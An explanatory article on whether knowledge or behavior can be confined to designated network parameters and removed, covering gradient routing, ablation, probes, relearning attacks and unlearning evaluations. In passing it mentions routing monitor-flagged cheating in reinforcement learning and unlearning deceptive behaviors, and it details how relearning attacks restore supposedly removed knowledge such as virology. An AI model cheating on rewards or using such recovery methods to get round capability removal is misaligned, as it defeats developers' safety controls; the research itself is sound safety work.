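# Testing whether knowledge or behavior resides only in designated parameters of a neural network

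## What it means for knowledge to sit in chosen parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or part of one), and it can have from a few million to many billions of parameters. The model stores what it learns from its training text in these parameters, but in ordinary training developers can't control which parameters store what. Several research groups have tried to change this by choosing some parameters in advance and training the network so that one body of knowledge, such as virology, collects there. They then delete those parameters. One training run could therefore produce both a model without virology for the public and a complete one for vetted laboratories. This approach depends on the knowledge being stored where the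 developers intended, which is hard to check.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent for the right token, and a loss of 4.0 to about 2 percent. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter were moved slightly on its own. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient by working backward from the loss through the network, and each training step moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small and specific dataset. Ablation means setting chosen parameters or their outputs to zero, or deleting them.

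The designated parameters are the ones developers choose in advance to hold the target knowledge; all others are non-designated. Forget data are examples of what should be removable, and retain data are examples of everything the model should keep. Forget loss is the model's prediction error on forget data it did not see in training, and retain loss is the same measure on unseen retain data.

### Finding a location and imposing one

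Most research on where knowledge lies starts from a model that has already been trained. Researchers alter the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, and look for where this changes the answer most. Causal tracing is the best-known technique of this kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes such searches as a standard first step before editing a model, but warns that a part of the network may contribute only a little to producing the answer even if altering it changes the answer sharply. The tools are improving. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's computation can be described as sparsely using individual neurons as using the specially trained decompositions that researchers had relied on instead.

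The layer where a fact appears to be stored can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) applied causal tracing to the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The tracing pointed to layer 16 when the prompt said the tower is "in the middle of" somewhere, layer 12 when the prompt was about finding it "in the city of" somewhere, and layer 20 for a third wording.

Redundancy may be part of the reason. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested two open models of 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for a minimal set of layers that must process the name for the model to answer correctly, and gave the layers outside the set activations from a prompt about someone else. For most facts, the set had several layers with gaps between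 them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set, deeper and longer, that was also sufficient. Finding one site where a fact matters therefore does not show that the rest of the network lacks it.

If developers choose before training which parameters should hold the knowledge, they do not have to search for those parameters afterward. However, they still do not know whether other parameters hold it too.

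### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general technique for controlling which parameters learn what. Each training example has a label, such as "forget" or "retain". The network makes its prediction as usual (the forward pass). As the error signal travels back through the network, a mask that depends on the label blocks or reweights it at chosen points, so that a forget example changes only the parameters that should learn from it.

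In ordinary backpropagation, the derivative of the loss with respect to an intermediate value *v* is a sum over all the values *u* that *v* feeds directly. Gradient routing puts a weight α into each term of the sum:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u \in \text{child}(v)} \alpha^i_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u} \, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

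Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the training example, *L* is its loss, and the tildes mark the routed derivative. The recursion starts at the loss, where the derivative is 1. If every α equals 1, the formula is ordinary backpropagation. If α is 0 on some connection, no error signal from example *i* passes back along it. The α values for an example make up its mask. In practice, people don't write a separate mask for each example. One mask for forget data and one for retain data is often enough, and these masks apply to only a few layers.

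In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, the whole operation takes one line per layer:

```python
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The variable `act` is the layer's output. The function `detach()` is a stop-gradient, which returns the same value but keeps backpropagation from reaching the computation that produced it. The line returns `act` where the mask is 1, so learning proceeds as usual, and the detached copy where the mask is 0, so no gradient passes. For any mask value *m*, the two terms add up to `act`, since *m* + (1 − *m*) = 1, so the prediction on that example doesn't change, but the gradient is multiplied by *m*. A mask value can also be negative, which moves the parameters behind that output in the direction that makes the example harder to predict.

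A hypothetical network with two weights illustrates the consequence. It predicts *a* + *b*, where *a* = 0.3 is designated and *b* = 0.5 is not, and the correct answer is 1.0. Ordinary training would raise both weights. If masking blocks updates to *b*, only *a* changes, and it stops at 0.5 because *b* supplies the other half. Deleting *a* afterwards lowers the prediction to 0.5, not to zero.

The absorption hypothesis gives a reason to let *b* take part. When the whole network runs on every example, useful features in the designated region already reduce the error on related text, so the other parameters have less left to learn. Cloud and colleagues contrast their method with DEMix layers, an older design that gives each domain its own subnetwork (an "expert") and runs only that expert on the domain's text. One expert cannot use what another has learned, so nothing discourages it from learning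 the same thing again from examples that lack the right label. The drawback of running the whole network, as the two-weight example shows, is that the designated parameters learn to complete what the rest already provides, so they do not necessarily contain all of the network's knowledge of the subject.

Blocking the signal at a layer's output also disturbs the gradients of earlier layers and leaves some non-designated weights free to learn from forget data. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead compute every gradient normally, then set those of the non-designated parameters to zero just before the update. They also switch off the designated parameters during the forward pass on part of the retain data, to train the network to work without them. The technique can be applied to behavior as well as knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended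 Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) let attempts that a monitor flags as cheating update only a removable add-on.

### Three claims in one word

When a developer reports that such training has localized some knowledge, the word can cover three claims:

- Removal: ablating the designated parameters takes the ability away.
- Absence: the remaining parameters do not contain the knowledge.
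- Costly recovery: nobody can restore the knowledge to the ablated model more cheaply than a model could learn it afresh.

A model can satisfy the removal claim and neither of the others. Suppose a model has a forget loss of 2.0 on virology, and ablation raises it to 4.0, so the ability is gone. Brief fine-tuning on a few dozen virology abstracts then lowers the loss, measured on different abstracts, to 2.1. If a model that never read any virology also starts at 4.0, and the same fine-tuning lowers its loss only to 3.7, then the abstracts evidently do not teach enough virology to explain the drop to 2.1. Most of the knowledge must have survived in the ablated model's remaining parameters. The designated parameters may have held little more than a last step that turned stored knowledge into words.

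Researchers call knowledge suppressed when it is still in the weights but no longer shows in the outputs. Suppression is common after post-hoc unlearning, which fine-tunes or edits a finished model to make it forget. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. The models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy.

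In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give an even cleaner example of how two models can agree in their outputs but differ greatly in what their weights contain. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second of the same design on English alone. They then trained a copy of the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically, and did the same with a freshly initialized network. Finally, they trained both copies and the English-only model on Korean for 500 steps. The copy that started from bilingual weights learned Korean much faster than the English-only model, while the copy that started from random weights learned it at about the same rate as the English-only model. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the forget data, had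 the same result. Neither experiment used ablation, but the results bear directly on ablation experiments, because forget loss measures only outputs. A high forget loss after ablation therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

### The tests and their yardstick

Each claim has its own test. An ablation test compares the losses before and after deletion. To test for absence, researchers either train a small model, called a probe, to predict the target information from the remaining network's activations, or estimate how much forget data the remaining parameters have in effect learned from. To test for recovery, they run a relearning attack, fine-tuning the ablated model on forget data and recording how fast the ability returns.

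The results mean little unless they are compared with a filtered reference model, which has the same design but is trained from scratch without the labeled forget data. Some papers call this model the oracle, and others call it the gold standard. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines "true forgetting" as matching, in both behavior and internal representations, a model that was never trained on the forget data.

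The reference model helps distinguish removal of knowledge from general damage after ablation. Deleting part of a network can hurt everything it does. In one of the language models that Cloud and colleagues trained, ablation at first raised the loss on ordinary web text more than the loss on virology. Deletion can also make the probabilities of certain tokens extremely low, which inflates the forget loss for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Shilov and colleagues correct for this by fitting one adjustment per vocabulary item after ablation, before they compare losses. The reference model also shows how high the forget loss should be. A model that has never read about viruses can still predict many of the words in a virology paper from general English, so a forget loss far above the reference model's is more likely a sign of damage than of thorough removal.

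Probes have a different weakness. They can succeed on a network that never saw the forget data. Cloud and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained to compress images of some handwritten digits also encoded the other digits well enough for a decoder to redraw them. A probe's success is therefore evidence against localization only to the extent that it exceeds the same probe's success on the reference model. The leakage ratio of Shilov and colleagues already includes a comparison with ordinary models, because it converts a forget loss into the amount of forget data that an ordinary model would need to reach that loss.

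Relearning attacks depend most heavily on the model used for comparison, because any working model will learn virology if trained on enough of it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) limit their attack to about half a million tokens in their main experiments and note that training on many more tokens should partly restore the ability even in filtered models. In *UNO* (2025), which deals with image generators, unlearned models of handwritten digits regained the forgotten digit less readily than a model retrained without it. For one type of generator trained on photographs of faces, the unlearned model regained the forgotten attribute more readily than the retrained model, and only this second result is evidence of hidden knowledge.

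Slow relearning can also mislead, because a model may relearn slowly when its general ability is damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that had undergone post-hoc unlearning. Two versions whose changes were mostly specific to the target topic regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Versions whose general behavior had collapsed regained little, so they could be mistaken for the most secure. A fair comparison needs a reference model of similar general ability.

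### Entangled knowledge

A model trained on filtered data may still have the knowledge that the filtering was meant to remove. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) keeps the phrase "gold standard" in quotation marks for this reason. Filtering removes particular documents, but not patterns that the model pieces together from other documents. For example, a model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still produce something that looks like Spiderman.

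Shilov and colleagues trained one model on Wikipedia without the articles classified as biology, and a second without those or the articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The second model had a higher loss on biology, so the articles on related subjects had evidently taught the first model some biology. Cloud and colleagues call abilities entangled when the computation behind one overlaps with, or depends on, the computation behind another.

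Suppose that a developer trains with masks and labels only the biology articles as forget data. An article on kidney disease goes into the retain data and updates the non-designated parameters, which pick up some physiology from it. After ablation, a probe finds that physiology there. The masking still worked, because it was only meant to keep the labeled biology articles from updating those parameters. Target knowledge in the non-designated parameters, or leakage, can come from a gap in the mask, from forget examples that nobody labeled, or from retain data on a related subject. The filtered reference model separates the first source from the other two. It trained on the same unlabeled and medical text, so its biology knowledge shows how much leakage to expect from that text, and only knowledge beyond that level counts against the masking.

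This makes the test result depend on the filter. The same ablated model could seem to have lost its biology knowledge when compared with the weakly filtered model, but to have kept some when compared with the strictly filtered one. And for a developer who wants a model ignorant of biology, matching the weakly filtered model may not be enough, however well the masks worked. But a stricter filter also harms knowledge of related subjects. Even removing only the biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environment, a loss that Shilov and colleagues estimate as equivalent to 7 percent of the training compute.

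Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, the processing a behavior requires, from a disposition, the processing that determines whether the behavior occurs. A security researcher and a criminal hacker need largely the same skills, so the hacker's skills are unlikely to be confinable to separate parameters. Cloud and colleagues speculate that the disposition to hack may be easier to confine. If that worked, the ablated model would still know how to break into a computer, so one could claim only that it lacks the disposition to do so.

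## Handwritten digits: decoding from the half of the code that should lack them

Cloud and colleagues first tried gradient routing on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and then rebuilds the image from it. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The encoder turns the 784 pixel values into 32 numbers, and the decoder turns these back into 784 pixel values. The goal was a code whose top 16 numbers describe only the digits 0–4 and whose bottom 16 describe only 5–9. If we treat 0–4 as the forget data, the top half is the designated part of the code, and nobody should be able to redraw a 3 from the bottom half.

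Every image went through the whole network. For images of 0–4, a stop-gradient kept the reconstruction error from passing back through the bottom half of the code. For images of 5–9, it blocked the top half instead. The loss also included an L1 penalty on the code's 32 numbers, which pushed each one toward zero unless it improved the reconstruction enough. A second penalty increased with the correlation between the two halves.

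To find out what each half contained, Cloud and colleagues trained two more decoders, which they call certificates. They trained each certificate to rebuild all ten digits from only one half of the code, without changing the code itself. If the main decoder can redraw a digit and the bottom-half certificate can't, the bottom half lacks information the main decoder needs.

On held-out images, the bottom-half certificate had a mean absolute error per pixel of 0.32 for the digits 0–4 and 0.08 for 5–9. For 0–4, it produced nearly the same picture whatever the input, which is about the best a decoder can do with an uninformative input.

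This result concerns only the code, not all of the network's non-designated parameters. The encoder's two hidden layers feed both halves of the code. The stop-gradients were applied at the code, so errors on all ten digits still reached those layers through one half or the other.

### Ten versions of the experiment

Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the method removed. The table gives the bottom-half certificate's average error over 20 runs of each version.

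| Training | Penalties on the code | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, one decoder | L1 and correlation | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, separate decoders for 0–4 and 5–9 | L1 and correlation | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Routing, one decoder | L1 only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing, one decoder | none | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, separate decoders for 0–4 and 5–9 | none | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Routing of 5–9 only; all digits train the bottom half | both, with stronger L1 on the bottom half | 0.23 | 0.13 |
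| No routing, trained on 5–9 only | weaker L1 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| No routing, trained on 5–9 only | none | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No routing, trained on all digits | L1 and correlation | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, trained on all digits | none | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The two versions with routing and separate decoders differ only in the penalties. The error on 0–4 was 0.33 with penalties and 0.09 without them. In the version without penalties, reconstruction error from 0–4 never passed through the bottom half of the code, but a certificate could still redraw those digits from that half almost as well as 5–9.

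The 0.09 error is no evidence of leakage, because a certificate redrew 0–4 with an error of 0.08 from the code of the filtered reference model, an ordinary autoencoder trained only on 5–9. The shared hidden layers did learn from all ten digits, but the reference model's result shows that such exposure isn't needed to reach a similar error.

The decoding works because features transfer between digits. A code that distinguishes one handwritten 8 from another has to record where the curves lie and how they slant, and a 3 consists of much the same curves. In an online discussion of the paper, Cloud and colleagues used this pair of digits to explain that their goal was "highly unnatural" because training favors features that many classes share. The certificate trains on pictures of all ten digits, so it can itself learn how to turn a description of strokes into a 3.

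Neither routing nor the penalties alone produced the split. The penalties without routing gave 0.13 on both groups. Training only on 5–9 with a weaker L1 penalty gave 0.27 on 0–4, so a strong enough penalty can make a code too specialized to transfer well, even without routing. That run is also the fairest comparison for the main result of 0.32, though a rough one because the penalty strengths differ. By that comparison, 0–4 can be decoded no better from the routed half than from a code trained only on 5–9.

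It may reveal even less, because routing blocked only the reconstruction error. The L1 penalty still applied to the bottom half on images of 0–4, with nothing to oppose it, so the encoder could learn from those images to set the bottom numbers near zero. An encoder trained on the forget data to empty the bottom half is different from one that never learned to encode those digits there. The certificates cannot distinguish the two cases, and they do not test how quickly brief retraining would refill the bottom half from the shared layers.

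The version with routing, one decoder and no penalties shows why the error on the retained digits matters. Its error on 0–4 was 0.32, the same as in the main result, but its error on 5–9 was also 0.32, so the bottom half had become useless for every digit. The single decoder may have come to rely on the top half for everything, though none of the ten versions tests this directly.

Cloud and colleagues also let images of 0–4 train both halves and raised the L1 penalty on the bottom half from 0.003 to 0.02. The certificate's error was then 0.23 on 0–4 and 0.13 on 5–9. This partial split is encouraging for cases where some forget data reaches the wrong parameters, but it required a large L1 penalty. Most other ways of dividing the digits gave similar numbers with less striking pictures, and one version split the code into ten parts, one per digit.

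### The same split in photographs

Cloud and colleagues tested whether digits were a special case by repeating the experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes such as otter, castle and oak. They used a 34-layer ResNet, a common design for image classification, with its convolutional layers as the encoder and its final pooling and linear layers as the decoder. Routing sent classes 0–49 to one half of the encoder's output channels and classes 50–99 to the other.

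The classes separated clearly, but the network's accuracy on new photographs fell significantly. The comparison network had neither routing nor an L1 penalty, so either could have caused the drop. Brief further tests suggested that routing caused it and that the L1 penalty only sharpened the split between classes. This fits the account of shared features. Edge detectors are useful for recognizing both otters and castles, so a network that has to keep the two classes separate must learn the detectors twice or do without them.

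The certificates were also weaker for the photographs. Each was only a pooling step and a linear layer, like the decoder it imitated, whereas the certificates for the digits were three-layer networks. A certificate's failure on a class shows that a linear readout cannot identify the class from that half of the channels, but a larger probe might.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, measured transfer in photographs directly, though for post-hoc unlearning and not for routing. They used one of CIFAR-10's ten classes as the forget data. In each network, they froze everything but the last layer and trained a new linear layer to recognize all ten classes. This probe identified 98.2 percent of the forgotten class's images in the original network and 45.1 percent in a network retrained from scratch without that class. Guessing would identify about 10 percent.

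Four unlearned networks almost never named the forgotten class in their own outputs, but the probe identified it in 70 to 83 percent of cases, so they had kept far more information about it than transfer explains. For a network unlearned with a method called UNSIR, the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class was 54.2 percent, much closer to the reference, but its accuracy on the other nine classes had fallen to 23.9 percent. For one unlearned with SCRUB, the probe scored 46.0 percent on the forgotten class and stayed accurate on the others, which is consistent with forgetting. But on a measure of how similarly two networks arrange the same images, SCRUB's network scored 0.517 against the retrained networks, while a held-out retrained network scored 0.800. Yong and colleagues therefore take a result outside the range of retrained models as showing a difference, but don't take one inside it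 as proof of forgetting.

### Probes that learn too much and probes that read too little

A probe has its own parameters, and with enough of them it can learn a task that the network under study never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the word representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's tag.

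A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8. The larger probe could learn nearly any labeling by itself, so its 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's real and control scores selectivity. When they cut the hidden layer to 10 units, the real score barely changed and selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6.

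*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that their particular control gives each word a single tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language. The best model for such a control task only memorizes, so the task may be too unlike the real one to calibrate it. Later work has designed controls for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes whose target labels depended partly on how early a state came in a model's reasoning. One of its controls therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, so that a probe got no credit for detecting position.

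A cleaner solution is to keep the removed material out of the probe's training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) did this with sequences from an artificial grammar, some of whose rules the model was supposed to forget. It trained the probe only on sequences that used the kept rules and tested it on sequences that used the deleted ones. If the probe succeeds, it cannot have learned the deleted rules from its own training. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may still represent those rules in a different form from the kept ones.

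Weak probes err in the other direction. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show how a language model can keep an answer where its own output layer cannot use it. Let *h* be the last internal activation vector, and let the output layer compute a score for each token as *Wh* + *b*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and it ignores any constant added to all of them. Now suppose that moving *h* along some direction *v* changes every token's score by the same amount λ, so that *Wv* = λ**1**. Then for any number *c*,

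$$\text{softmax}(W(h + cv) + b) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b + c\lambda\mathbf{1}) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The value of *c* could encode the supposedly forgotten answer without affecting the output, and a probe with its own weights could decode it.

Reisizadeh and colleagues attached a new output layer to each internal layer of unlearned models, trained it to write out answers to 80 percent of the forget questions, and tested it on the rest. One of the unlearning methods, RMU, scrambles a model's internal activations on forget data. It had done well against earlier linear probes that chose among multiple-choice answers, but the new probes recovered considerably more from RMU models. The new output layer is also linear, so the difference came largely from asking for a written answer instead of a multiple-choice one. The probing experiments didn't include a model that had never trained on the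 forget set, so they don't show how much of the probes' success came from training on the 80 percent or from guessing.

### Probing the rest of a language model

Suppose a developer deletes the designated parameters of a language model and probes what remains for knowledge of virology. The activations always carry information about the prompt, so a probe that recognizes a question as being about viruses may only be detecting the words in it, just as the digit certificates detected strokes. To show that the remaining network stores knowledge, the probe has to recover something that neither the prompt nor the probe's training examples supply, and has to do so better than it would on a filtered reference model.

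Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, built several of these safeguards into a probe for memorized text. They trained the probe to distinguish memorized passages from paraphrases, then tested it on a passage it had not seen. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe to distinguish two sets of paraphrases, neither of them memorized. The control probe reached roughly 70 percent accuracy in the middle layers of one model and 80 percent in another, where chance is 50 percent. Without this control, ordinary differences in wording would have been mistaken for memorization. Even after this correction, a randomly initialized network showed an apparent memorization effect of 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained network.

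They also trained a small model that had memorized secret sentences to imitate one that had not memorized them. It stopped reciting the sentences, but the probe scored 0.922 on it and at most 0.661 on the model it imitated, which is evidence that some trace of them remained.

A low probe score suggests erasure only if the probe works on the intact model. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a probe meant to predict which items the original model would give in on. The probe did barely better than chance even on that model, so the paper leaves open whether the precursor of the behavior survived unlearning. Accuracy far below chance doesn't show erasure either. After one of Rupa and Andy's interventions, a two-way probe got every held-out passage wrong, so reversing its answers would get every passage right.

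With a sound control and a reference model, a probe can show that the remaining network still computes some of the target knowledge. A failed probe doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent, because the result covers only that kind of probe and the layers and prompts tested. In another of Rupa and Andy's tests, a linear probe fell to chance at a layer where the best nonlinear probe still scored 0.789.

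Probes are also limited because they read activations, while the knowledge is in the weights. For example, the deleted parameters might have recognized the names of viruses, while later, non-designated layers held the facts about them. After deletion, nothing triggers those facts, so they never appear in the activations and even a perfect probe finds nothing. A little fine-tuning could rebuild the recognition step and make the facts accessible again.

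## Language models pruned or edited where a fact was thought to be stored

Another way to test a claim about where a model stores knowledge is to change the weights there and see what the model loses. In most such experiments, researchers search an ordinarily trained model for the neurons or layers that seem to hold a fact or concept, then delete or rewrite them. Researchers who delete designated parameters have to interpret the same kind of evidence.

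### Pruning the neurons for place names

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tried to delete the concept of location names from three small language models: DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They first fine-tuned each model to pick out the names of people, places and organizations in text. To find the neurons for this concept, they ranked all neurons by the size of the difference between their average activation on words labeled as locations and their average activation on other words. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained each model on the same task.

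The table gives the F1 score over all kinds of names. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and neurons deleted | Before | After deletion | 2 epochs later | 8 epochs later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, concept half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
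| DistilGPT2, concept half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained nearly everything it had lost to pruning within two epochs of retraining, and the concept of place names reappeared in other neurons. The neurons most sensitive to place names were most concentrated in DistilBERT's sixth and last layer before pruning and in its fourth after retraining. In DistilGPT2 the peak moved from the sixth layer to the fifth, and in GPT-2 the concept spread fairly evenly across layers. The neurons that came to represent place names had often responded to related words before. One DistilBERT neuron that at first responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" later responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" too.

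The fast recovery doesn't show that the knowledge had survived, because Lo and colleagues retrained the model directly on the deleted task and had no reference model that had never learned it. The retraining also took two epochs, only one fewer than the original fine-tuning.

It is also doubtful that the pruned neurons held the concept. In DistilGPT2, deleting a random half of the neurons did much more harm than deleting the concept half. Lo and colleagues note that the model recovered more slowly after random pruning, and take this as a sign that rapid recovery is specific to concept neurons. A simpler explanation is that the random half included more of what the task needed. In DistilBERT, the F1 score fell by 94.9 percent for location names and by 96 percent for all names together, so the deletion disabled the whole task, not just the one concept.

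Further training may change where a fact is stored, even without pruning, so locations found in the original model may be out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares localization methods by how well they predict which components will matter after an update, and finds that gradient-based methods do so better than others.

### How ablation misleads in both directions

Deleting a component that supports everything a model does will also impair its recall of place names. A researcher who measures only that recall may wrongly conclude that the component stored the names. Deleting an equally large random set of parameters from the same layers for comparison, and measuring abilities that should survive the original deletion, can help prevent this error.

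Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two components can each supply a fact, deleting only one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither holds it. The researcher has to delete both to find the copies. Hochman and colleagues found alternative sets of layers for most facts, which suggests that such redundancy is common.

Compensation can hide where a fact is stored even when the network has no second full copy of it. Later layers take the output of earlier layers as input, so deleting an earlier component can change their output immediately, without retraining. Suppose component A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a later component B adds 1 point because the answer is already well supported. With A deleted, B adds 3 points. The total falls only from 4 to 3, so the ablation measures A's contribution as 1 point, although A had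 added 3.

When someone tries to remove knowledge from a model, redundancy and compensation make the deletion fail visibly because the model still answers, while damage to the model makes the deletion appear to succeed.

### Causal tracing and where edits work

Causal tracing avoids deletion. It disrupts the input and then looks for the activations that repair the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the procedure with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

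1. Run the model normally and save its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors that represent the words "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and a few neighboring layers put back the activations saved in step 1. Record the new probability of "Seattle", then do the same for every other token and group of layers.

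The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring one group of activations raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5. A large effect shows that those activations carry enough information to bring the answer back.

Tracing had already guided the design of ROME, which changes a fact by rewriting one weight matrix in a single layer's MLP. Many researchers regard the MLP, the block that processes each token separately, as the main store of facts. On average, tracing had found the strongest effects in early and middle layers, so ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. But when Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts one by one, the effect for many of them peaked in other layers, such as layers 16 to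 20.

Facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 were not the easiest to change there, as they should have been if an edit works best where a fact is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

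ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which may have left little variation in success to explain. They also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasure, which lowers the probability of the true answer instead of raising that of a false one. Across these experiments, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

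The proposed explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer can override what the others contribute, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports an extreme case in image classifiers fine-tuned on every CIFAR-10 class but one. When only the final classification layer could change, accuracy on the missing class fell from 94 percent to zero, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 93 percent. Fine-tuning the whole network in the same way left accuracy on the missing class at 48 percent on average. Changing only the final layer therefore looks like the more thorough removal when judged by outputs alone, even though it left all earlier layers unchanged, including whatever they had learned about the missing class.

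### Editing the layers that look a fact up

The best evidence that location does matter comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They accept that causal tracing is a poor guide, but argue that it finds the wrong kind of component. On their account, a model recalls an athlete's sport in two stages. MLP layers first look up the sport and add information about it to the internal representation of the athlete's name. Later components extract this information and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure effects on the output tend to select these later components, and editing them leaves the fact accessible by any other route, such as a question in a different format.

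To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned only the MLP layers over which the probes' accuracy rose sharply, training the models to give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they made the same edits in components chosen by causal tracing, in random components, in all MLPs and in the whole model. All the edits except the last two changed the same number of parameters.

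Guo and colleagues also tested the models with multiple-choice questions, which differed from the prompt used for editing. The models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer far more often than the others. The team also fine-tuned the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 percent of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. Probes showed that the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after edits guided by tracing. After lookup edits, the probes found less of this information than in any other version of the model.

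The choice of components made a large difference in tests that try to get past the model's ordinary output. But the relearning evidence comes from a single task. When the edit covered every athlete in one sport, the answer for the rest could be inferred from half the athletes. On the more varied facts in the CounterFact dataset, none of the edited models relearned anything, so that test could not distinguish between edit locations.

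The 20 percent figure, if it is read as an accuracy, is below chance. There were only three sports, so a model with no information about these athletes would guess about a third of them correctly. The score is likely lower because Guo and colleagues taught the models false answers, which persisted through the retraining. This is evidence that the edit lasted, but not that it erased what the models knew about the athletes.

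### Resetting weights selected by the forget data

Causal tracing and fact lookup concern facts that a model can state, while a second line of research asks where a network memorizes individual training examples. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found that memorization depends on a small number of neurons scattered across many layers. They also devised example-tied dropout, a training method that steers memorization into preselected neurons that a developer can later remove. It is an early relative of the methods that train designated parameters.

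Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, turned the idea of scattered neurons into an unlearning method for image classifiers, called DEL. It gives each weight θ<sub>j</sub> the score

$$s_j = |\theta_j \cdot g_j|$$

where *g<sub>j</sub>* is the gradient of the loss on the forget data. A weight scores highly if it is large and the forget data are sensitive to it. DEL averages the highest scores within each neuron or channel, selects the top channels up to a limit such as 30 percent of all parameters, resets them to fresh starting values, and fine-tunes them on the retain data.

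In one experiment, the forget data were half the images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes. After DEL reset 30 percent of the weights, the network's accuracy on those images was within half a percentage point of a filtered reference model's. Its accuracy on new images was 2.2 points lower than the reference model's.

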